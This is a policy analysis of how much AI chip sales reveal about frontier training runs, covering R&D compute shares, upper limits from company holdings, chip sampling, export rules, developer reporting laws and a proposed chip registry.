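The best-known estimate of final training's share is for OpenAI in 2024, so it is almost two years old. Epoch AI started with press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. OpenAI also recorded $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost it spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion and total R&D compute $5 billion.

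Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for OpenAI's models cost about $500 million, or 10 percent of R&D compute spending. The estimate covers models that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. This later window allows for the time between training a model and releasing it.

Most of that seems to have gone to one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a total of roughly $390 million. In a separate article, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's main training stage cost about $200 million, which would cut the share for all final runs to about 6 percent. The share would also fall to about 7 percent if OpenAI had spread its research costs over four years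 instead of two.

The spending figures came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the rest of the year. Nobody outside the company knows exactly how it distinguished training from research.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong.

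| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from its training compute:

cost = FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

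For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia H800s, at 25 percent utilisation, would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for most training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial answers, uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5 to 20 percent in the article but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The lower range would make reinforcement learning more expensive and raise the share for final runs.

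MiniMax's high share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Denain and Wu estimate that the main one, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, which is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its R&D total includes compute services from outside suppliers but not its own hardware.

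Three companies are too few to establish whether those behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs. They might, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax's result fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't.

All three shares measure spending, which is closer to chip-hours than to FLOP. Chips often sit idle during experiments, either between jobs or after a failure, while developers try to keep them busy throughout a final run. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

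Newer figures are available for the split between R&D and inference, though apparently not for final runs. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, half of its compute bill. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, so R&D's share was 60 percent.

Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the R&D share has risen since then. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending, down from 44 percent a year earlier, and free access took at most 7 percent. That left at least 66 percent for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Employees' use of Claude is inference, so the 66 percent includes some spending on chips that weren't being used to develop models.

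Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how a developer uses its chips. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was nearly 15 times its level a year earlier, while its compute costs were four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Using revenue to estimate Anthropic's inference compute would have greatly overestimated the increase.

### Less training compute for GPT-5

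A developer can train its next flagship model with less compute even while it rents many more chips. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less, although the exact totals are uncertain. OpenAI's total compute more than quadrupled over 2025, the year it released both models. Its spending on R&D compute also rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Later estimates put the 2025 figure at $8 billion.

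Developers train language models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then improves its answers, for example by having it practise reasoning through problems. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI illustrates this for GPT-4.5 with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. It estimates that with the new reasoning methods, a developer could match that performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

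OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time. Epoch AI thinks competition pushed the company to release a smaller model sooner. The experiments still used a lot of compute, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run used less.

Compute sold worldwide in 2025 was about 2.7 times the 2024 total. A regulator who used sales to predict the size of OpenAI's next final training run would have expected it to be larger than the last one, but it was smaller. The pattern was similar at other developers. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute for the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

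Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon rival pre-training compute, and Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Training runs could then grow faster than chip sales for a while, because developers already have much more compute than their recent final runs required.

### From compute sold to final training

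We can use the estimates above to calculate roughly how much of the compute sold by the end of 2025 went to final training at OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta. All figures are in H100e.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| Running | 12 million | 16 million | 18 million |
| Used by the five developers | 4.3 million | 6.1 million | 8.9 million |
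| Used for R&D | 2.1 million | 3.4 million | 5.9 million |
| Used for final runs | 130,000 | 340,000 | 1.3 million |
| Final runs as a share of compute sold | 0.6% | 1.7% | 7% |

The calculation makes these assumptions:

- Chips take two quarters to enter use in the low case, one in the central case and half a quarter in the high case. Retirements are zero.
- The five developers' compute is the sum of the low ends, medians or high ends of Epoch AI's estimates for each company.
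- R&D takes 50, 55 or 66 percent of each developer's compute. The first figure comes from OpenAI and the last from Anthropic, and the central figure is between their shares for 2025.
- Final runs take 6, 10 or 23 percent of R&D compute. The first two are versions of the OpenAI estimate for 2024, and the last comes from MiniMax.
- A dollar buys the same amount of chip time for a final run as for other R&D.

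The low case uses all the low assumptions and the high case uses all the high ones, so the true figure is probably closer to the middle. The result also leaves out final training runs at smaller developers and in China.

Converting the central case into FLOP also requires assuming a utilisation rate and a number format. If the 340,000 H100e ran all year at 30 percent of their 8-bit speed, they would perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Training with 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation would halve that total.

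In the central case, an analyst who assumed that all the compute sold went to final training runs would overestimate the compute used for those runs about 60-fold. Better sales figures would hardly narrow the range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the share of R&D compute that goes to final runs. The high assumption for that share is almost four times the low one, while the highest estimate of the five developers' compute is only about twice the lowest. If a developer doubled its compute and halved the share it used for final runs, its final training compute would stay the same, but its suppliers would record only the doubling.

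## Could sales data reveal a single large training run?

Even very accurate world sales figures can't reveal a single large training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk, would need only about 0.2 percent of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. Records of each company's chips are more useful because they can show who could carry out such a run, although they don't show whether anyone did.

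### The chips one run needs

Rearranging the formula for a run's compute gives the number of chips it needs:

chips = FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × length of the run in seconds)

An H100 is rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 40 percent utilisation it performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. The table shows how many H100s would be needed to finish in 90 days and compares that number with the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025.

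| Training compute | Chip-days | H100s for 90 days | Share of working compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 3,250 | 0.02% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 32,500 | 0.2% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 14.6 million | 163,000 | 1.0% |

A developer could halve the number of chips needed either by doubling the length of the run to 180 days or by training with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Newer chips also reduce the number needed. Epoch AI rates a GB200 as equivalent to 2.53 H100s, so about 12,850 GB200s, or roughly 180 racks, could do the work of 32,500 H100s.

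### Errors larger than the run

Nvidia said it had shipped about 460,000 more Blackwell chips than Epoch AI's sales model had counted. At roughly 2.5 H100e each, the missing chips could carry out 35 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time. Surplus Hoppers in the model offset part of the error, but the remaining gap of about 800,000 H100e is still enough for 25 runs. Other uncertainties in the supply figures are just as large:

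| Uncertainty | Size (H100e) | Runs of 10^26 FLOP at once |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips missing from the sales model | 1.15 million | 35 |
| Correction to the Trainium2 estimate | 730,000 | 22 |
| Width of the range for chips smuggled to China | 1.3 million | 40 |
| Working compute, if the deployment lag is two quarters instead of one | 4 million | 120 |

The same problem applies to larger runs. As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 90-day run would have to be about five times that size to need 800,000 H100e.

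Even perfect sales figures wouldn't reveal a single large training run, because developers can train on chips they already own or rent. World totals also can't show how many large runs take place. Epoch AI extrapolates that developers will have released around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If each took exactly 10^26 FLOP, the 30 final runs together would occupy about 240,000 H100s for a year, or 1.5 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025.

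Single runs may become easier to see if they keep growing faster than the supply of chips. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the compute sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If both rates continued and runs stayed the same length, the share of the world's compute needed for a frontier run would double each year, so a share of 1 percent would become 8 percent after three years. A share of 8 percent would be close to the net error in the Nvidia estimate, but an analyst would still have to know that the chips were all working on one job.

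### Upper limits from a company's holdings

One developer's whole fleet is large enough to measure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and its central estimate of that fleet is 1.74 million H100e. If OpenAI had put all of it into one 90-day run, the total would have been:

1.74 million × 989 trillion × 40% × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP

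The 90 percent interval for OpenAI's fleet implies a training run of 3.8 × 10^27 to 6.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Assumptions about the run matter more than the uncertainty in the chip count. A cautious regulator that allowed for 8-bit training and a 180-day run would get about 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP, four times the central figure, and a better chip count would do little to narrow that gap.

OpenAI would be very unlikely to reach even the central figure, because its chips also serve customers and run experiments. In 2025 it used about half its compute for R&D, which would reduce the limit to 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. If only a tenth of R&D compute went to final runs, as estimated for 2024, a fleet of that size would use about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP on all its final runs in a whole year.

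Upper limits are better for ruling companies out. A company with 2,000 H100s would need four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a regulator interested in runs of that size could reasonably ignore the company unless it also rented chips. To allow for uncertainty about number formats and the length of runs, the regulator might question every company with access to at least 8,000 H100e. All five leading American developers would be far above that threshold. SpaceXAI, the smallest of them, had enough compute at the end of 2025 for 19 such runs at once.

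A similar limit applies to a single data centre. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculates how many copies of GPT-4's training run the largest site could complete in a month using 16-bit numbers. At about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP each, 20 runs come to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP a month. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. Developers can spread one run over several sites, so a regulator should base its limit on all the compute a developer can use.

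### Building a list of candidates

Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by thoroughly reviewing recent models from seven companies known to have enough hardware for large-scale training: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It also searched benchmark rankings and popular downloads for models from other developers.

The second search was necessary because 13 of the 33 models on the resulting list, which runs to about mid-2025, came from companies outside the seven. Five of those were from Anthropic, which rents its chips, and others came from smaller developers such as Mistral and Inflection. A list based on well-known hardware owners would have missed all 13. A regulator with full records of sales and rentals should do better, but to find training runs of 10^25 FLOP it would have to look at companies with only a few thousand chips, or fewer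 if they trained for longer.

Knowing about developers' hardware helped Epoch AI judge individual models. Epoch couldn't calculate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it thought both probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, partly because their developers had ample compute. It also doubted that some highly rated image generators had exceeded that threshold, because their developers had limited resources. These are reasonable guesses, but a company with plenty of chips can also train small models.

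Changes in a company's chip holdings can give some warning of larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Over those two years, the largest 90-day run it could have carried out grew from about 3 × 10^26 to 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP. This increase was easy to notice, but OpenAI was already expected to train large models. It would be more useful to discover that a company that had never trained one had suddenly acquired 30,000 H100s. The company might only plan to rent them out or run models for customers, so the regulator would have to ask what they were for.

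### Sampling the chips

Inspectors could check the training runs that developers declare without examining every chip. Shavit (2023) proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then check that the parameters saved by a random sample of chips matched the declared runs.

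Large runs would be easy to catch this way because they involve so many chips. If a run uses a share f of a company's chips and inspectors examine n of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one chip from the run = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a company has 1.74 million H100s and uses 32,500 of them, or 1.9 percent, for an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP. Examining 160 of the company's chips would give a 95 percent chance of finding one that took part. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, examining about 30 would give the same chance.

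Sampling depends on a complete list of chips, since inspectors can't select one they don't know about. Shavit therefore includes supply-chain monitoring in the proposal and points out that untracked chips limit how small a run inspectors can reliably detect. The smallest detectable run is already large, because one organisation with just 5 percent of the 660,000 H100e that smugglers are thought to have taken into China could carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

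Chips already in use are another obstacle. When Shavit wrote, companies had bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme needs. They have since bought millions more. Shavit expected old chips to matter less as newer ones became faster, but that will help only if the newer ones have the necessary features.

### A test on Grok 4

Estimates of Grok 4's training compute came largely from xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. Epoch started from what it knew about the training of the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. This calculation, which didn't use chip sales, gave 246 million H100-hours.

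At 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 246 million hours comes to about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI gives for the model elsewhere. Utilisation of 57 percent, or some use of 8-bit numbers, would explain the difference. Both totals are clearly above 10^26, but a law with a threshold of 4 × 10^26 FLOP would apply only to the higher one.

Epoch AI also estimates that the training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. It calculated both figures from the number of chip-hours, so neither is independent evidence for that number. A meter reading could have provided independent evidence, but gas turbines seem to have supplied most of the power at xAI's Colossus data centre at the time, so local grid records would probably have missed much of the electricity.

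Purchase records would at least have identified xAI as a candidate. Training Grok 4 in 90 days would have taken about 114,000 H100s, more than three times the number needed for 10^26 FLOP. Colossus 1 held more than 220,000 GPUs by May 2026, and that many H100s could perform about 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. This upper limit is unusually close to the estimates for Grok 4 because the run apparently needed a large share of xAI's chips. xAI may have had fewer chips during the run, and a regulator would have needed dated delivery records to calculate the limit for that period.

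Company statements have also been important for other models. Anthropic told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a quotation posted by the blogger Willison (2025). The claims are consistent, since a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. But both came from Anthropic, and no outside record confirmed either.

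When developers disclose little about training compute, analysts estimate it from indirect evidence. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's figures, describes estimates based on hardware and training time, cost, or benchmark scores. The benchmark method assumes that models with similar scores used similar amounts of compute. When Epoch AI tested it on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

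Two methods of estimating GPT-4.5's training compute give figures that differ by a factor of four and fall on either side of a 10^26 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a low-precision figure that seems to come from benchmark scores. Epoch AI also estimated the model's cost, using ranges for the number of chips and the training time. The middle of those ranges, about 63,000 H100s for 122 days, implies roughly 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

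### Closed models of 2026

Even less information is available about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that both Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the number of GPUs at more than 100,000. Neither said how long the run lasted. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model's abilities but not its training compute.

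Sales data help catch a mistake in PC Gamer's report, which describes the hardware as 100,000 "server racks". At 72 GPUs per rack, that would be 7.2 million GPUs, more than twice the number of Blackwells Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. Huang must have meant 100,000 GPUs, which agrees with Brockman's statement.

If the GPUs were GB200s, 100,000 of them would equal about 253,000 H100e. At 40 percent utilisation, they could have performed 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days with 16-bit numbers, or 3.1 × 10^27 in 180 days with 8-bit numbers. Not knowing the run's length or number format leaves a twelvefold range. The 90-day, 16-bit figure is 7.8 × 10^26, about a seventh of the upper limit from OpenAI's holdings at the end of 2025. OpenAI probably had many more chips by the time it trained Astra, so the limit would have been even looser.

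A brief search found no independent estimate of total training compute for Astra or any other closed model released in 2026, though one may exist. The best public evidence about the year's most prominent run seems to be two remarks by executives with a commercial interest.

### Does compute still indicate capability?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that even a perfect measurement would have limited value, because developers can get more capability from less compute. If the new reasoning methods cut pre-training needs roughly tenfold, as Epoch AI estimated from limited data, a company with 3,250 H100s could do what previously took 32,500. The reduction depends on the benchmark.

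More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. Llama 4 Behemoth, a Meta model trained with an estimated 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, didn't clearly outperform the best models from rival developers. A regulator that ranked OpenAI's models by training compute would probably have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the measurement because its utilisation is low. At 10 percent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP would take 130,000 H100s for 90 days instead of 32,500. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning may therefore be easier to notice from a company's chip holdings than its FLOP total suggests. It is also unclear whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data.

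Defenders of compute monitoring accept much of this criticism. Sastry and colleagues list limits of their approach that include algorithmic progress and specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute. They want regulators to use compute alongside other methods and to focus on industrial-scale computing. Shavit claims more narrowly that the runs most likely to produce abilities society hasn't seen before will also need the most chips.

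The largest developers can use efficiency improvements too, so a new method often lets them build a better model instead of the same one with less compute. Smaller developers may match last year's best model with a tenth of the compute, but by then regulators have had a year to study what such a model can do.

Astra gives the defenders some support. Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training compute was growing too quickly to remain a small part of the total. By one estimate, it could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would rise from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 100 percent in eight months, and further growth would then require much larger budgets.

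The prediction seems to have been right. If GPT-4.5 took about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, Astra would have used less only if it finished training in about a month. OpenAI's most capable public model so far was also, according to Brockman, the first it trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. One model can't settle the dispute, but it suggests that GPT-5 was a temporary exception and that training the most advanced models still takes very large GPU fleets.

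Compute is therefore still a reasonable first filter for finding the developers most likely to produce something new. It is a poor guide to which of their models is most capable, and it can't show that a company with few chips is harmless, because that company might have adapted someone else's model. Shavit notes that people can copy a trained model without detection and run it on consumer hardware, where sales records for AI chips would not help.

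A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as efficiency improves. If a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP later takes 10^25, a regulator that wants to track everyone who can build it must lower its cautious cut-off from 8,000 H100e to 800. At $25,000 per chip, 800 H100s would cost about $20 million, which many universities and ordinary companies could afford. Sastry and colleagues recommend updating controls regularly and leaving small-scale computing alone, but a regulator following their advice would eventually have to choose between the two.

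## What must chip sellers and cloud firms report, and what could a reporting law add?

As of early December 2026, no US or EU law appears to require chip designers or cloud firms to regularly report their total sales and who their customers are, as drug companies must for antibiotics. US export rules require suppliers to check whether foreign customers have links to China, and other laws require developers to disclose facts about their largest models. A law requiring sales reports could help a regulator find developers that failed to make those disclosures.

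### Proposals that never took effect

The United States came closest to routine reporting in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed requiring quarterly reports. According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a company would have had to report if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or had a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, with its chips networked at 300 gigabits a second or faster. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions from BIS.

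Each report would have covered the past quarter and plans for the next six months, according to the Federal Register (2024). Sales records can't provide this advance notice. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new.

The duty fell on developers and on whoever held a cluster, so a chip seller would not have had to report its sales. Cluster owners would have reported each cluster's location and total computing power, which don't identify who rents it. The threshold for reporting a cluster was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit rating or 100,000 at their 16-bit rating, but 32,500 are enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A cloud firm could therefore have hosted such a run on a cluster too small to report, and BIS would have depended on the developer to disclose it.

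BIS collected one round of answers through a compulsory survey, which it sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, and BIS seems never to have issued a final rule.

Another proposal, from January 2024, would have put duties on cloud firms. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. If a foreign customer's purchase could result in training a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, the provider would have had to report it within 15 days and estimate the number of operations in the training run. These reports would have given a regulator almost exactly the record it would want, but only for foreign customers. The customer-identification part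 rests partly on a 2021 order, so it did not lose all of its legal basis in 2025. Even so, Commerce appears not to have finalised the proposal.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a version that also covered domestic customers, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required operators of very large clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one.

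### What export rules make suppliers find out

The supplier duties now in force concern China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre that they know will provide a "significant volume" of compute to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

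"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has 15,824 units (989 trillion operations a second × 16 bits), so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, those chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just short of the EU's 10^25 threshold. A Chinese company that stayed under the limit at one site would therefore struggle to train a frontier model there.

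A customer might instead rent from several cloud firms. Five sites with 700 H100s each would be enough for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Using the five sites for one run might make them count as linked, but each cloud firm would see only its own part of the run.

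BIS expects exporters to keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its own customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before shipping. Exporters must also tell recipients that switching to restricted customers later would require a licence. A chip can therefore need a new authorisation even if it hasn't moved or changed owner.

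Most of this information stays in company files, but some goes to the government. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, though American-headquartered companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Lawyers disagree about who must report. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a monthly duty on the recipient, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter must report. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, and companies must tell BIS when they use that exemption. These notices give BIS an unusual record of what some chips are for.

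Licence files are a poor substitute for delivery records. None of the nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the US Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200s.

These export requirements do little to help monitor training inside the United States, which Epoch AI estimates has 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022. An American developer can rent 100,000 chips in Texas without triggering any of them.

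### Duties on developers

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers must also document how much compute and time training took, and the Commission can request those records. These records provide information missing from chip sales data, but they come from the company the Commission is supervising.

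California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. They must report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't require developers to report their training compute regularly. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois also places its duties on developers rather than on their suppliers.

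The thresholds in these laws and proposals measure different things, but a common unit makes them easier to compare:

| Rule | Threshold | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| US export rule, November 2026 | 12 million units of processing performance | 760 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for one model | 3,250 for 90 days |
| California and New York | 10^26 FLOP for one model | 32,500 for 90 days |
| US cluster proposal, 2024 | 10^20 operations a second | 50,000 to 100,000 |

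All the developer laws depend on companies to recognise that they have passed a legal threshold and report it. Regulators could use supplier records as a check. If a company had rented 50,000 H100s for six months and had published no safety framework, California could ask what it did with them. The company might have used them to serve customers or train many small models, so the records alone would not justify a penalty.

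### A register of chips

Sales totals don't show who holds a chip after its first sale, so several researchers have proposed a chip registry, an official record of each AI chip's holder and transfers. The registry in Shavit's 2023 inspection scheme would start near the factory, because only a few plants can make the most advanced chips, and then track who owns them.

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry to which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Each chip would carry a unique identifier. Governments could then add up how much compute each company or country held on a given date. Grunewald and Fist had recommended a narrower version in 2023, aimed at smuggling, in which officials would register exported chips and inspect a random sample.

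Suppose a factory ships a chip. The designer registers its serial number, and the server maker, the cloud firm and any later buyer each confirm receipt. Both sides must report each transfer because otherwise a smuggler could record a sale to a company that knew nothing about the sale. If the seller reports a shipment and the buyer doesn't confirm it within a month, the registry flags the chip.

Scrapping is harder to verify because a false report would permanently hide a diverted chip. If owners falsely reported 2 percent of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 as scrapped, 320,000 H100e would disappear from the registry, enough for about ten runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. A workable registry would need a recycler to confirm the serial number or an inspector to see the dead chip. A warranty replacement would require closing the old chip's entry and opening one for the new chip.

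Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would allow Commerce to keep something close to a registry of exported advanced chips, recording where each one is and who uses it. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text a House committee passed in March wouldn't require Commerce to keep this record. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, wants it to be compulsory because it could also help verify a future treaty. The bill mainly requires exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion, which could be software, hardware or periodic audits.

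The Act was not yet law in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott approved its inclusion in the annual defence bill on 3 December, the last such approval it needed. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, which they have done every year for half a century. If the March deadlines survive, exported chips will need a basic mechanism about a year after enactment. Stronger mechanisms could take four years, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and two more to require them.

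### Location checks, inspections and meters

A location check can confirm that a registered chip is roughly where its owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply signed with its own secret key, and the server measures the delay:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds is at most about 600 kilometres away. A round trip between Singapore and Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres apart, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Relaying the message can only lengthen the delay, so someone trying to fake a chip's location would need to steal its key. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because congestion also causes delays.

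Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already uses data from servers and communication delays to assess where GPUs are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are newer cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips.

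The tool is ready for customers but covers few GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the total at just over 100,000, less than 2 percent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for firms that refuse. It hasn't given a start date either, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software runs on Hopper chips, but only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin also support cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine. Location reports for the millions of older chips are therefore probably easier to fake.

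Physical inspections need no new technology, and a small random sample can expose a large loss. Megaspeed's imports exceeded Nvidia's catalogue of its equipment by 50,000 GPUs, or 37 percent. If that share of a registered fleet were missing, an inspector checking seven random serial numbers would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Finding a 1 percent loss with similar confidence would take about 300 checks. The owner must not know in advance which chips the inspector will choose. Rehman objects that the Act's "periodic" audits might give owners time to move evidence, and wants random or very short-notice visits as well.

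Location checks and inspections don't show who is using a chip or for what. A usage meter would record how long each chip worked, and perhaps how many operations it performed, in a form the owner couldn't alter. Adding up these readings across a cluster would replace the guesses about utilisation and running time in the formula for a run's compute. AI chips already report their activity and power use to the software that manages them. They seem to lack a secure way to pass those readings to an outsider, and no regulator appears to rely on one yet. A meter would also need some way to tell training from inference, such as Shavit's saved copies of model parameters, which are still a research proposal.

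### A supplier return for AI chips

A regulator could start without new hardware by copying the antibiotic returns. Companies would report physical units in a standard form, and the regulator would convert them into H100e itself, so every filer would use the same conversion. One form for sellers and another for data-centre operators would cover the following:

| Field | Who reports it | Counterpart for antibiotics |
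|---|---|---|
| Chip model, number shipped and serial numbers | Seller | Product and number of packs |
| Buyer, its ultimate parent and the delivery site | Seller | Farm identifier in Denmark's VetStat |
| Shipping date | Seller | Date of purchase |
| Date each batch was switched on | Operator | None |
| Opening stock, receipts, transfers, retirements and closing stock | Operator | None |
| Chip-hours for each large customer, by chip model | Operator | Amount dispensed to each farm |
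| Largest linked cluster assigned to that customer | Operator | None |
| Chip-hours used by the operator's own teams | Operator | None |
| Main purpose, as the customer describes it | Operator | Estimated split by species |

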